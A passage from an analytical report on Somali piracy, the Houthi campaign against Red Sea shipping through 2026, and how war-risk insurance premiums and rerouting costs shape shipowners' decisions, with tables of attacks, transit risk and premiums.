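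Both changes came within about a year of the arrival of the EU's warships, so foreign pressure may partly explain them. It can't fully explain them, because pirates still captured 50 ships in 2010 and kept them elsewhere. Xarardheere was one of the busiest anchorages from 2009 to 2011.

Money may not have been the only motive for sheltering pirates. Marchal (2011), in *Somali Piracy*, describes fishing communities that often suffered from pirates but still saw them as nationalists avenging foreign ships' intrusions into Somali waters. Westberg doubts that this grievance created the pirate groups. Organized piracy did not develop around the tip of the Horn, where the fishing grounds are richest and fishermen complained loudly about foreign trawlers. Afweyne said that his men had captured the *Semlow* in 2005 to defend the seas against illegal fishing and waste dumping. But the ship was carrying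 World Food Programme cargo, and his group released it for $100,000.

### Why piracy stopped in 2006

For several months in 2006 there was almost no piracy off central Somalia. In an article for The Global Observatory, Shortland attributes this to fighting on land. The Islamic Courts Union, an alliance of Islamist courts from Mogadishu, was battling for the anchorages, and pirates could no longer count on anyone to keep a ship safe. Elsewhere she writes that the Courts raided Hobyo, one of the pirate towns, because pirates were interfering with local trade. The two explanations differ, since in the first the pirates lost the order they depended on, while in the second a new ruler threw them out to protect trade.

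Westberg's chronology doesn't fit either explanation well:

| Date | Event in central Somalia |
| --- | --- |
| November 2004 to January 2006 | War between the Suleiman and Sa'ad clans kills 300 to 400 people |
| December 2004 | The Indian Ocean tsunami wrecks the fishing industry |
| March 2005 | Pirate attacks begin, during one of the deadliest clan battles |
| 25 February 2006 | The clans sign a ceasefire |
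| May 2006 | Attacks have stopped |
| August 2006 | The Courts arrive; in Hobyo they talk to the elders and enter peacefully |
| 1 November 2006 | Pirates from Hobyo return to sea |
| December 2006 | An Ethiopian invasion breaks up the Courts' rule |

Piracy began during a war and stopped about three months before the Courts arrived. It resumed while they were still in power. Westberg attributes the piracy to the coast losing its main livelihood, fishing, in the tsunami and its security in the clan war. In the affected fishing villages, loans rose from 8 to 55 percent of income. Peace between the clans then made piracy less attractive for a while, but fishing did not recover.

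The dates seriously weaken Shortland's reading, and 2006 should not count as proof that fighting on land stops piracy. The dates don't show that peace stopped it either, because pirates captured two ships within a few days in early April, well after the ceasefire. The southwest monsoon, which makes the sea rough for small boats from about June to September, may have prolonged the lull.

A narrower version of the theory still fits the evidence. Pirates seem to have needed one armed host who could hold the anchorage, or a successor who would take the same money, but not peace in the whole region. The Suleiman were the dominant clan around Xarardheere throughout the war, and a clan can guard a few miles of beach while at war with its neighbour. Shortland also found from ships' tracks that in later years pirates left captured vessels where they were during battles ashore.

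A fight over territory can increase piracy, because local leaders need money, or stop it, because nobody can guarantee a safe anchorage. Unless someone can tell in advance which effect a fight will have, protection theory is compatible with almost any result.

### Order on land and a weak state

A gang with a captured tanker needs supplies, guards and neighbours who won't steal the ship. These are easier to get where somebody is in charge. That person must also be willing to ignore the law, which is easier where no national government can punish him. De Groot, Rablen and Shortland (2011), in *Gov-aargh-nance*, therefore expected crime to rise as governance improves from near-anarchy, then fall as the state becomes strong enough to suppress it. They found this "hump-shaped" pattern for small-scale maritime crime in worldwide piracy data. Ransom piracy is a different business, so the finding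 is better evidence for the general idea than for what happened in Somalia.

A simpler view is that Somalia had pirates because it had no state. A 2008 op-ed for the US think tank FDD blamed piracy on the lack of a government in the former Somali state, except in Somaliland, the northwestern region that governs itself without international recognition. In a 2013 article for the World Bank, the economist Quy-Toan Do called piracy "a symptom of the breakdown of Somalia's political system".

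But the state collapsed in 1991. Westberg counts 34 hijackings from then until the end of 2004, or between two and three a year, and most of the victims were slow vessels close to shore. Pirates hijacked 179 ships from 2005 to 2012, or about 22 a year. The state's collapse affected the whole coast throughout both periods, so it can't by itself explain why piracy took off in 2005 or why it did so in Xarardheere and Hobyo.

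State collapse was probably still necessary for piracy. Car hijackings in Puntland rose from 92 in 2006 to 172 in 2007. In April 2008 Puntland stopped paying its security forces, and piracy spread along its coast that year. Do's position is closer to Shortland's than the quotation suggests, because he too wanted governments to concentrate on the people who enabled piracy. They disagree more about the remedy. The World Bank thought a lasting solution required a Somali state that worked both nationally and locally. Shortland and Varese thought roads and harbours might persuade local leaders to give up piracy even if the state stayed fragile, and Puntland's president had repeatedly asked for a road to Eyl.

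The new wave of piracy offers a weak test. A writer for Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, visited Eyl after Puntland's election cycle ended in January 2024 and found that pirates had not returned to its bay. In April 2026, however, pirates took the *Sward* to an anchorage near the port of Garacad, also in Puntland, according to Nairobi Law Monthly. Having a port nearby ought to have made local leaders hostile to the pirates. Perhaps the port earns too little to matter, or perhaps the leaders objected but could do little.

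### The Houthis as their own protectors

The Houthis control their own coast and govern the land behind it, where they collect taxes and conscript fighters. Their leader, Abdul Malik al-Houthi, turned a faction of mountain fighters into a force of tens of thousands with Iranian support, according to MarineLink's *Houthi Advance Toward Bab el-Mandeb Raises New Shipping Threat* (2026). A donor might hope to pay a Somali clan to turn pirates away, but the Houthis have no separate host to pay, so an enemy who wants to remove their base has to defeat them on land.

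The Houthis do not fit the pattern that Shortland and Varese found in Somalia, where trading ports kept pirates out. Hodeidah is a major port, and the Houthis have used it as a base for attacks on shipping. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Houthis choose their targets. Somali pirates frightened away the traders whom a port would have taxed, whereas the Houthis can fire at a passing tanker and leave alone a ship bringing grain to Hodeidah. The Houthis also fight for political aims, so they may accept losses that a clan elder living on harbour fees would not. Air strikes have hit Hodeidah because of its role in the attacks.

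### The battle for the coast in 2026

When the Houthis declared their embargo on Saudi Arabia in July 2026, they had a large safe base, but it was not in the best place for attacking ships. Government forces held Yemen's southwestern tip and the islands beside the shipping lane. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Break Through Towards Bab el Mandeb* explains that the Houthis' coastline was further north, where the Red Sea is wide and ships are harder to attack.

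On 3 September they began a ground offensive to change this. Hallam's *Yemen* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP had counted 129 deaths by the next day. The heaviest fighting was for the high ground above the port of Mokha, about 70 kilometres north of the narrowest part of the strait. The Houthis took Mokha on 10 September, and government troops withdrew south towards Dhubab, on the mainland opposite Perim Island (Xinhua, *Yemen's Houthis seize control of Red Sea city of Mocha*, 2026). The Houthis took Dhubab too. On 11 September their fighters reached Perim by boat and found that the government's soldiers had left the day before, according to The Brussels Times' *Houthi rebels capture a strategic island in Bab el-Mandeb straight* (2026). Further north they landed on Zuqar and the Hanish islands, where defenders had driven off several earlier attacks.

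The government's counteroffensive, Operation Dawn of Yemen, had extensive Saudi air support and aimed to retake Houthi territory as far as Sanaa. On 5 October the government announced that its troops had recaptured Mokha. A source on the ground told Xinhua that the troops had taken neither the city nor the port and called the announcement "premature", though a Houthi officer admitted to losing more than 56 fighters. The government gave up any ground it had gained near the strait in mid-November, when it pulled its troops back to defend Aden.

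| Place | September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mokha | Houthis capture it on the 10th | Unclear, but government forces have left the area around the strait |
| Dhubab | Houthis capture it by the 11th | Probably Houthi, for the same reason |
| Perim | Houthis land on the 11th | Houthi, with fewer than 100 troops |
| Zuqar | Houthis capture it | Apparently still Houthi |
| Hanish islands | Houthis land there | Unclear |

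The entries for Perim and Zuqar come from Altman (2026), *Hangars On Key Bab al-Mandeb Strait Island Airfield Obliterated*. Altman reports that the Houthis have held Perim continuously since September, but The Maritime Executive implied in November that they had lost it and could return. Either way, the Houthis were in a stronger position at the strait in December than before the offensive.

### What the coast added to the missiles

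The Houthis denied that they were fighting for the strait. They said they could already control traffic in the Red Sea and wanted to end a Saudi blockade of their territory. The claim about traffic was partly true, because by early September they had hit several commercial ships from their old positions and killed people on board. Mohammed al-Basha, who runs a US risk advisory firm, thought they wanted Mokha or the strait so they could bargain with the government and the Saudis from a stronger position.

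The new ground lets the Houthis use cheaper weapons. Perim is less than two miles from the Yemeni mainland and about 13 miles from Djibouti, so every ship in the strait passes fairly close to it. Altman lists small guided drones, explosive boats, anti-tank missiles and rocket artillery among the weapons that could reach ships from there. A group that depends on long-range missiles has to ration them, but if it can also use anti-tank missiles, it can threaten many more ships for the same money. It still has to hit a ship as large as a tanker hard enough to do serious damage.

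The islands are also useful for watching ships. Government forces had used Zuqar, which is about seven kilometres from the northbound shipping lane, to track ships and intercept smuggled weapons. By taking it, the Houthis gained a lookout post and removed an obstacle to their own supplies. Observers on an island can see a ship that has switched off its AIS transmitter. This matters for selective passage, which means attacking some ships and sparing others according to owner, flag, cargo or destination. On the day Mokha fell, a Houthi-run office announced that the Red Sea was safe for all shipping companies except Saudi ones (Alashray, Ali and Choukeir, 2026, *Houthis Seize Mocha, Tightening Grip on Bab el-Mandeb and Red Sea Shipping*). Shipowners have more reason to rely on such a promise if the Houthis can tell whose ship is passing.

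Crews in speedboats based on Perim could also board ships. Altman suggests that with both islands the Houthis might copy Iran, which directs ships at Hormuz through a narrow passage between two of its own islands. That would be closer to controlling traffic through the strait than to denying ships passage.

According to *Ship traffic in Bab Al Mandeb strait halves as Houthis seize control* (Rahman, 2026), traffic through the strait halved as the Houthis took Perim. Container lines still returned to the Red Sea that autumn.

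Perim has an almost ideal position, but it is hard to defend and would make a very unsafe base. It is well within range of Saudi aircraft and drones, and satellite images show that three hangars there were in ruins by late October, most likely after an air strike by the Saudi-led coalition. The Houthis can risk a small garrison there because they keep most of their fighters and weapons on the mainland.

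## The Houthi attacks on shipping, 2023 to 2026

The Houthis did most of their damage to shipping before they held Mokha or Perim. From a coastline further north, they sank four merchant ships between 2023 and 2025, but other ships kept sailing past throughout. At its lowest, traffic through the Bab el-Mandeb was down about 60 percent, according to the *Red Sea Brief* (2026), a bulletin from the shipping data firm Lloyd's List Intelligence.

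An attacker who closes a strait stops every ship, including those whose owners would take the risk. Under denial, the strait stays open and each owner decides whether the voyage is worth the risk. Cautious owners leave first and bolder ones stay, because the attacker can't stop the ships of owners who aren't frightened.

Houthi officials have blurred this difference. On 20 July 2026 their military spokesman, Yahya Saree, announced an embargo on Saudi Arabia, while the deputy head of their media office wrote that the strait would be closed (Khaled 2026, *Yemen's Iranian-backed Houthis announce a maritime embargo against Saudi Arabia*). By the end of the month the Houthis were saying that the strait was not completely closed. ICPS's *From Disruption to Coercion* predicts lasting insecurity rather than a sustained closure. The Houthis also have a reason to avoid a closure, since it would stop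 ships coming from the south from reaching Hodeidah.

### The first campaign, November 2023 to December 2024

When the Houthis captured the *Galaxy Leader* on 19 November 2023, they said they were targeting ships linked to Israel. The capture alone scared off few owners. In December the Houthis extended the threat to any ship heading for an Israeli port, and in January 2024, after American and British air strikes on Yemen, they extended it to American and British ships. According to Lloyd's List Intelligence, the large-scale diversions began when the attacks started to look indiscriminate and owners concluded that every ship was at risk.

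The Houthis attacked ships with missiles, drones and unmanned boats loaded with explosives. The newspaper Lloyd's List counted 15 ships attacked in the last six weeks of 2023, according to Maritime Professional's *Suez Canal Rebound Muted Despite Houthi Attack Stoppage* (2026). ACLED, a research organization that records political violence around the world, reported 150 attacks on commercial ships in 2024 in *Regional power struggles fuel simmering tensions across the Red Sea* (2025).

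Few of these attacks were disastrous for the ship. NewsNation's *What to know as Yemen's Houthi rebels launch new, more violent attacks* counts two ships sunk and four sailors killed up to December 2024, all in 2024. By the middle of that year, the owners still using the route had become hard to deter. In June the Houthis hit two ships so badly that their crews abandoned them, and one sank. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Red Sea Update* (2026) found that 224 large cargo ships went through the strait that week, compared with 221 the week before.

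### Two sinkings and a suspension, 2025

The Houthis then attacked no merchant ships for about seven months, a period that included a ceasefire in Gaza and the American bombing campaign in Yemen. In early July 2025 they sank two ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*, within days of each other. They attacked each ship repeatedly.

By November 2025, the campaign had sunk four ships and killed at least eight seafarers, according to *Houthis Declare Suspension of Red Sea Attacks, But Maritime Threat Remains* (Schuler, 2025). Subtracting the toll up to December 2024 leaves two sinkings and at least four deaths in 2025, when ACLED counted only seven attacks on merchant ships. The Houthis sank as many ships as in 2024 and killed about as many seafarers with about a twentieth of the attacks, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of how dangerous they were.

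Transits rose by nearly 10 percent in the month after the sinkings, according to PortNews, and an analyst quoted by Lloyd's List put this down partly to "risk normalisation" among some owners. The Houthis fired at the tanker *Scarlet Ray* near Yanbu on 31 August and missed. On 29 September they hit the Dutch-owned *Minervagracht* in the Gulf of Aden, their last attack on a ship for almost ten months.

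The Houthis communicated the suspension in a letter to the military wing of Hamas, which the Associated Press reported on in November. The new Houthi chief of staff, Yousef Hassan al-Madani, wrote that if Israel resumed its attack on Gaza, the Houthis would "reinstate the ban on Israeli navigation in the Red and Arabian Seas". He made no promise to shipowners, who learned of the arrangement from the press.

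ACLED attributes the drop in attacks on shipping during 2025 to a change of strategy, not to a lack of weapons. The Houthis fired at Israel 125 times in the first eleven months of the year, more than twice as often as in 2024, so they still had missiles and drones. That may have changed in 2026. Khaled reports that several Houthi members told the Associated Press that drones were running low and that the war in Iran was delaying new supplies.

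### The bans of June and July 2026

In February 2026 the Houthis threatened to attack ships again if anyone attacked Iran, and JMIC (2026) raised its threat level for the Red Sea to critical. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In March the Houthis fired missiles at Israel but not at ships.

In June the Houthis reimposed their ban on Israeli-linked ships, an option al-Madani's letter had left open. They seem not to have attacked any ship to enforce it. *Cargo Ship Reports Attack Off Yemen, Adding To Red Sea Risks* (Burkhardt, 2026) describes armed men attacking a cargo ship on 5 July, but ACLED's records show no Houthi attack at sea until 22 July. This may be because there were no Israeli-linked ships to attack. During the earlier pause, the security firm Ambrey noted that Israeli-owned ships had stayed away from the Red Sea, so Houthi intentions towards them remained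 untested (Freight News, *Houthi pause signals slow Red Sea transit resumption*).

The July ban was a response to the bombing of Sanaa's airport, which happened as a flight from Iran was due. The Houthis blamed Saudi Arabia, although Yemen's recognized government said it had carried out the bombing itself, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict in Yemen and the Red Sea*. The Houthis announced the ban on 20 July, "effective immediately", and gave few details. Al-Basha, the risk adviser, told Reuters that the announcement would probably disrupt shipping even without an attack (*Houthis Threaten Saudi Shipping With New Naval Blockade*, 2026).

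He was right within a day. On 21 July the Houthis warned that they might target any vessel calling at a Saudi port, anywhere within range of their weapons. The Houthis had not yet fired at a ship, but Arab News' *Why are the Houthis miscalculating this time around?* (2026) reported that four Saudi crude tankers had turned back.

This rule was far broader than the June ban because it covered any ship that traded with Saudi Arabia, whatever its owner or flag. But the Houthis have not described it consistently. A Greek tanker loading at Yanbu was a target under the July wording but safe under their announcement on the day Mokha fell, which exempted all companies except Saudi ones.

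### What the Houthis hit in 2026

On 22 July the Houthis claimed to have set two Saudi tankers, the *Encelia* and the *Layla*, on fire. The *Encelia* did burn, but only the Houthis reported a hit on the *Layla*. By late August they claimed to have attacked eight Saudi-linked tankers and forced 29 to turn back. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Threaten to Expand Blockade Claiming Eighth Attack on Saudi Tankers* found documentation for five of the eight attacks. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British naval centre that takes distress reports in the region, counted one confirmed hit. Saudi Arabia confirmed damage to a second tanker, the *NCC Masa*, according to *Houthis escalate attacks in Red Sea and on Saudi Arabia* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026).

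UKMTO recorded seven attacks in the Red Sea and Gulf of Aden in 2026 up to 28 August and listed six of them.

| Date | Ship | Place | Connection | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 July | *Encelia*, tanker | Southern Red Sea | Saudi-owned | Fire |
| 4 August | *Faize Noore*, cargo dhow | Just north of the strait | No known Saudi link | Apparently sunk |
| 5 August | *Daisy*, tanker | Gulf of Aden | Saudi, according to the Houthis | Explosion close by |
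| 11 August | *Tihamah*, small cargo ship | At anchor near Perim | Egyptian-owned, linked to Yemen's government | Four crew killed |
| 18 August | Unnamed vehicle carrier | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| 24 August | Unnamed tanker | Off Yanbu | Saudi-owned | Hit |

The last attack took place roughly 1,000 kilometres north of Yemen. At that distance the Houthis were no longer relying on their position at the strait, and a tanker couldn't escape them simply by leaving through Suez.

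MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) reported that the *Tihamah* attack killed three Pakistanis and an Indonesian, and that a drone then injured three coastguards who were trying to rescue the crew. UKMTO's total of six deaths since the blockade began evidently includes two government fighters. The Associated Press' *Iranian-backed Houthis kill six in attack on vessel in Bab el-Mandeb* (2026) counts them among the *Tihamah* dead, while the Council on Foreign Relations attributes their deaths to a separate attack. The Houthis did not claim responsibility for the *Tihamah* attack or the one on the dhow.

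Attacks on ships became less frequent after August, while the war on land grew. On 4 October a tanker's crew reported several explosions near their ship south of Mokha. On 25 November the Saudi-led coalition shot down a drone near the port of Jeddah, and a projectile slightly damaged the port of Jazan. Four days later the Houthis ordered shipping companies to remove their vessels from every Saudi port on the Red Sea and claimed to have attacked Jeddah. Saudi Arabia had not confirmed any damage when The DeepDraft published *Houthis Order Ships Out of Saudi Red Sea Ports* (2026). The ceasefire offer to Riyadh, which included an end to blockades, came the day after the order.

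The toll by phase looks like this:

| Phase | Attacks on merchant ships | Ships sunk | Seafarers killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November to December 2023 | 15 | 0, and one captured | 0 |
| 2024 | 150 | 2 | 4 |
| January to November 2025 | 7 | 2 | At least 4 |
| December 2025 to 19 July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 July to 28 August 2026 | At least 6 | 1 dhow | 4, besides two fighters |

### Why the counts differ

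The table combines three counts because no single one covers every phase. The first row comes from Lloyd's List, the next three from ACLED and the last from UKMTO. Lloyd's List counted 99 Houthi attacks and hijackings of ships up to January 2026. Of these, 15 were in 2023 and 84 in the next two years, for which ACLED counted 157.

The counts differ partly because they use different units. A newspaper that counts the ships attacked should get a lower number than researchers who count each violent event, since the Houthis may attack the same ship more than once. The two may also treat failed attacks and unproven claims differently. UKMTO's definition of an attack includes hostile action against a ship, the firing of weapons, and an exploding drone that lands near the vessel, so a near miss that harms no one may count. In the summer of 2026, the Houthis could be said to have attacked eight Saudi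 tankers, attacked five, or hit one, depending on how much proof was required.

The counts still all show that 2024 was by far the worst year and that attacks nearly stopped in 2025. But the estimated risk to a single ship in 2024 differs by a factor of two depending on the count.

### The risk on one voyage

Dividing the number of attacks by the number of transits through the strait gives a rough estimate of the risk. This report has no full count of transits for 2024, but June had about 222 a week, which at that rate makes 11,500 over a year. Kuehne+Nagel's *No sign of Red Sea return despite ceasefire* cites a Lloyd's List average of 950 a month for the following winter, which gives nearly the same yearly total.

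The monthly figures for 2025 add up to about 11,000 transits through November. The estimate for late 2023 is rougher. Lloyd's List's *Bab el Mandeb transits hit highest level in nearly two years* says that the 1,128 transits in November 2025 were less than half the monthly level before the Houthis seized the *Galaxy Leader*, so the earlier level was more than 2,256 a month, or about 3,200 in six weeks. For the blockade, Lloyd's List Intelligence gives an average of 273 transits a week from 27 July to 23 August 2026, and its bulletin of 13 August gives 269 for the week before.

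| Period | Attacks ÷ transits | Risk per transit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November to December 2023 | 15 ÷ 3,200 | 0.5%, or 1 in 210 |
| 2024, higher count | 150 ÷ 11,500 | 1.3%, or 1 in 77 |
| 2024, lower count | 77 ÷ 11,500 | 0.7%, or 1 in 150 |
| January to November 2025 | 7 ÷ 11,000 | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600 |
| 20 July to 23 August 2026 | 5 ÷ 1,361 | 0.4%, or 1 in 270 |

(The lower count for 2024 is the 84 attacks from Lloyd's List minus ACLED's seven for 2025.) The risk of sinking was far smaller, with two ships sunk in 2024, or about one for every 5,750 transits. But a ship on a regular service goes through many times. If every ship ran the same risk, a ship that made the passage monthly in 2024 had a 15 percent chance of being attacked at least once by the higher count, and an 8 percent chance by the lower.

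These figures probably overstate the risk for a large ship that wasn't on any Houthi list. The transit counts leave out cargo ships below 10,000 deadweight tons and miss some ships that switched off AIS, while the attack counts include small vessels and ships that were far from the strait. Without the dhow and the *Tihamah*, the risk in the last row falls to 1 in 450.

These figures greatly understate the risk to a ship that was on a list. In the first two weeks of the Saudi blockade, 107 tankers from outside the shadow fleet went through the strait. The Houthis claimed attacks on three Saudi tankers in that time, and Saudi Arabia reported damage to a fourth. Four out of 107 is 3.7 percent, ten times the average for all ships over the five weeks. Even this rate is too low, because many of the 107 had nothing to do with Saudi Arabia. The ships in most danger had also largely stopped sailing,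 so nobody can know what would have happened to them. A low attack rate may mean that the Houthis were weak, or that the owners they wanted to frighten had already obeyed.

The risk per transit also depends on traffic, because an attacker with a fixed number of missiles is more dangerous to each ship when fewer ships sail. If traffic had stayed at its old level in 2024, the 150 attacks ACLED counted would have meant a risk of about 0.6 percent per transit instead of 1.3 percent. The owners who left therefore made the voyage look more dangerous for those who stayed, and perhaps made it more dangerous.

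### Choosing which ships to spare

The Houthis wanted most ships to believe they were safe, because selective passage depends on it. It also depends on telling ships apart, and radar doesn't show who owns a ship. The Houthis could look up a ship's flag and owner in commercial databases and follow its AIS signal to see where it was going.

Many captains tried to show the Houthis that their ships were not targets. In the Red Sea, some crews used the destination field in their AIS broadcasts to announce that everyone on board was Chinese, or that the ship had no connection with Israel. Anyone can type such a message, so it proves nothing on its own. It can still help if the Houthis check it against a database, or if they are so reluctant to hit a Chinese ship that they hold fire when in doubt.

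Captains have to leave AIS on to broadcast a message, but those with something to hide switch it off. An average of 70 tankers from outside the shadow fleet sailed the Red Sea with AIS off each month from April to June 2026, and 86 did so in July. If all the harmless ships identify themselves, the silent ones start to look guilty. This should push more owners with only a slight connection to Saudi Arabia to broadcast too, and leave the ships that keep AIS off more exposed.

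Some ships passed without a published exemption. Ali (2026), in *Why did the Houthis break their maritime silence to target Saudi oil?*, points to two ships that carried Saudi crude to China through the strait on 23 July, the day after the attack on the *Encelia*, and takes this as a sign that the Houthis exempt some ships. That is plausible, but two ships on one day could also have been lucky. Within a week, China's largest state-owned tanker companies were withdrawing their biggest tankers from the Red Sea trade, so they evidently didn't want to rely on an exemption.

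### Old records and distant connections

Commercial records can be out of date. In March 2024 the Houthis hit the *Huang Pu*, a Chinese-owned tanker, although they had promised to spare Chinese ships. The tanker had recently belonged to a British company, and the Houthis had probably used a record that still listed the British owner.

In other attacks, the Houthis followed their announced rules but applied them very broadly. The *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C* were Greek-operated, and other ships in their companies' fleets had called at Israeli ports. Later that year JMIC (2025) advised any company planning a transit to examine its business structure and its ships' previous port calls. A captain can't undo a port call that another ship in the fleet has already made.

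The 2026 attacks are harder to classify. UKMTO judged that the threat matched the published blockade, and three of the six attacks it listed were on ships with a Saudi connection. The dhow and the *Tihamah* had no known Saudi connection. The Maritime Executive's *Four Killed as Houthis Attack Egyptian Ship Supporting Yemen's Government* links the *Tihamah* to the other side in Yemen's civil war, so the attackers may well have known what ship it was, even though attacking it fell outside the rule the Houthis had given shipowners. All four seafarers known to have died by the end of August were on the *Tihamah*.

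### Whether mistakes help the attacker

Suppose a ship that defies a ban has a chance *a* of being attacked, and a ship that respects it has a chance *b*. If the Houthis never make mistakes, *b* is zero. An owner deciding whether to drop a Saudi customer cares about *a* minus *b*, which is how much obeying lowers the risk, while an owner with no Saudi customers who is deciding whether to sail cares only about *b*.

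Mistakes raise *b*. With *a* at 4 percent and *b* at 0.1 percent, an owner can avoid nearly all the danger by obeying. With *b* at 2 percent, obedience removes only half of it, and the owner may prefer to go around Africa and keep the customer. Mistakes therefore widen denial by frightening owners whose ships the Houthis never meant to threaten, but they weaken selective passage by making obedience less worthwhile. Attacks on the wrong ships also use up weapons, which lowers *a*.

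The two main phases of the campaign fit this explanation fairly well. Owners left in large numbers around the start of 2024, when the attacks looked indiscriminate. In 2026 the Houthis mostly kept to Saudi-linked targets, and total traffic fell by about 15 percent, while traffic by tankers outside the shadow fleet fell by about 40 percent. But the 2024 attacks were also far more numerous, and owners in 2026 had two years of experience with the danger, so inaccuracy can't fully explain why ships left the lane.

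Whether general fear among shippers helps the Houthis depends on whom they want to hurt. Israel receives little of its trade through the Red Sea, but general fear put pressure on many other governments, which might then press Israel. The Houthis can damage Saudi Arabia directly, so frightening everyone else mostly makes enemies. A mistake therefore hurts them more in 2026 than it did in 2024.

The Houthis may still widen the threat deliberately. In October, Martin Kelly of the security firm EOS Risk Group warned in The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Reports Attack South of Bab el-Mandeb* that they had tended to add new kinds of target when fighting escalated. The 29 November order to leave Saudi ports went to shipping companies in general, so it also applied to a French container ship unloading in Jeddah. By the next day, container lines had not visibly changed their plans, and the Ocean Alliance,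 a group of carriers, still intended to send its main Asia–Europe service back through Suez in both directions.

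## Insurance, rerouting and the shipowner's decision

In late September 2026, the owner of a tanker with no Saudi connection typically paid 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the ship's value to insure one Red Sea voyage against attack. Insurers quoted around 3 percent for a Saudi-linked tanker calling at Yanbu, according to MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Insurance Triples Amidst Global Shipping Tensions* (2026). For a ship worth $100 million, the premium would be about $250,000 without a Saudi connection and about $3 million for the Saudi-linked voyage to Yanbu.

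None of this money reaches the Houthis, but an owner who faces such a bill may reroute the ship or turn down the cargo, even if nobody has ever fired at one of his ships. People in the business disagree about how much of this insurers cause and how much would happen anyway because owners and crews are afraid.

### How war-risk cover works

A shipowner usually insures the ship against accidents under one policy and against war under another. In peacetime the war policy costs very little relative to the ship's value. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents the insurers at Lloyd's, calculates that insuring an average family car at the same rate would cost less than £1 a year. Insurers can afford to charge so little because the contract lets them change the terms when the danger rises.

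They do this partly by naming dangerous waters. The Joint War Committee, whose members come from Lloyd's and London insurance companies, publishes a list of these areas. An owner who wants to send a ship into a listed area has to negotiate extra cover and pay a war-risk premium for that voyage. The premium typically buys seven days of cover, and the underwriters who set the price review it every 24 hours.

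Insurers can also send a notice of cancellation. *Strait of Hormuz*, a guide by the insurance broker Howden, explains that the insurer cancels the old terms and reinstates the cover at a new price. Owners usually get seven days' notice, but sometimes only 72 or 48 hours. Howden's staff knew of no underwriter who had failed to reinstate cover after the notices of early 2026.

The committee reacts quickly to attacks. On 29 July 2026 it moved the boundary of the Red Sea area northwards because the Houthis had attacked two Saudi-linked ships, according to gCaptain's *London Insurers Widen Red Sea High-Risk Zone After Houthi Attacks* (2026). gCaptain puts the new boundary close to Jizan, near the Yemeni border, but Lloyd's List Intelligence reports a shift of about 800 kilometres that brought Jeddah and Yanbu into the area. The Lloyd's List account fits better with what insurers were charging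 at Yanbu by September.

The owner buys the cover, but when a customer charters a ship for a period and chooses its voyages, the contract usually requires the customer to reimburse the extra premium. Even if the customer is willing to pay, the standard clauses that Howden describes allow the owner to refuse an order if the owner or the captain reasonably judges that the ship may be exposed to war risks. This right is less clear when the ship is still weeks away from the danger.

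### Premiums from the Somali years to 2026

London insurers listed the Gulf of Aden as a high-risk area in May 2008 because of piracy. By the end of that year, the extra premium for one passage had risen from about $500 to as much as $20,000, according to a US government estimate. That was still only 0.02 percent of the value of a $100 million ship. Pirates captured a small share of the ships that passed and usually gave them back. Many owners bought separate cover for ransoms.

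The Houthis could destroy a ship, so insurers charged far more to cover that risk. They quoted roughly 0.7 to 1 percent in early 2024, when attacks were frequent. By the time of the Gaza ceasefire in October 2025, the rate was about 0.5 percent. Schuler (2026) reported in *Suez Canal Traffic Stalls at 60% Below Normal* that it fell to 0.2 percent in early December, the lowest since November 2023.

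The embargo on Saudi Arabia reversed this within a day. On 20 July 2026, before the Houthis had fired at any ship, the general rate rose from 0.3 to 0.75 percent, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Red Sea Shipping Insurance Rises After Houthis Announce Blockade* (2026). The announcement alone added $450,000 to the cost of a voyage for a $100 million ship. Three days later, after the attack on the *Encelia*, insurers were charging very different rates for different ships and ports, according to MarineLink's *Shipping Insurance Costs for Red Sea Voyages Surge After Houthi Attacks* (2026).

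| Date | Ships with no Saudi link | Ships with a Saudi link | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the ceasefire of October 2025 | 0.5% | Same | Schuler |
| Early December 2025 | 0.2% | Same | Schuler |
| 17 July 2026 | 0.3% | Same | Maritime Logistics Professional |
| 20 July 2026 | 0.75% | Same | Maritime Logistics Professional |
| 23 July 2026 | Over 1% in the southern Red Sea | Up to 3% in the south, about 0.1% at Yanbu | MarineLink |
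| 24 September 2026 | 0.2–0.3% | About 3% at Yanbu, 7% or more further south | MarineLink |

These are quotes brokers and insurers described to reporters. Nobody publishes the rates owners finally agree to, and discounts are common. According to the September article, the Yanbu premium had tripled from less than 1 percent in early July. If the July quote of 0.1 percent is right, the premium had risen about thirtyfold.

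The last row is the most surprising. In the month the Houthis took Mokha and Perim, underwriters were charging unconnected ships no more than they had before the embargo. The underwriters must have believed that the Houthis would keep to their list.

The premiums of 2024 look high compared with the average danger. By ACLED's count, about 1.3 percent of transits that year led to an attack. If an average attack destroyed a tenth of the ship's value, which is a high estimate because only two of the 150 attacks sank a ship, insurers would expect to lose 0.13 percent of a ship's value per transit. They were charging at least five times that. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a war can produce many large claims at once. *War Risk Claims Top $2 Billion as Shipping Attacks Spread Beyond Hormuz* (LaRocco, 2026) reports that the payout to owners whose ships were damaged in the Iran war was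 the second biggest for marine underwriters in more than a decade.

### When the detour is cheaper

Rerouting here means going around the Cape of Good Hope instead of through the Red Sea and the Suez Canal. It takes longer and uses more fuel, but it saves the owner the war-risk premium and the canal toll. For a ship worth $100 million that costs $60,000 a day to run, a 12-day detour, which is in the middle of the usual range, costs $720,000. If the canal toll is $400,000, the two routes cost the same when the war-risk premium is $320,000, or 0.32 percent of the ship's value.

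By this calculation, the owner should have gone around Africa in 2024 and also just before the ceasefire, when a 0.5 percent premium made the canal $180,000 more expensive. By December 2025 the premium had fallen to 0.2 percent, and the canal was $120,000 cheaper than going around Africa.

The daily cost and the toll in this example are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the daily cost. In September 2026 an oil producer had to pay at least $500,000 a day to charter a tanker, according to MarineLink.

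| Ship | Cost of a 12-day detour | Toll saved | Premium at which the routes cost the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million, $60,000 a day | $720,000 | $400,000 | 0.32% |
| $200 million, $60,000 a day | $720,000 | $400,000 | 0.16% |
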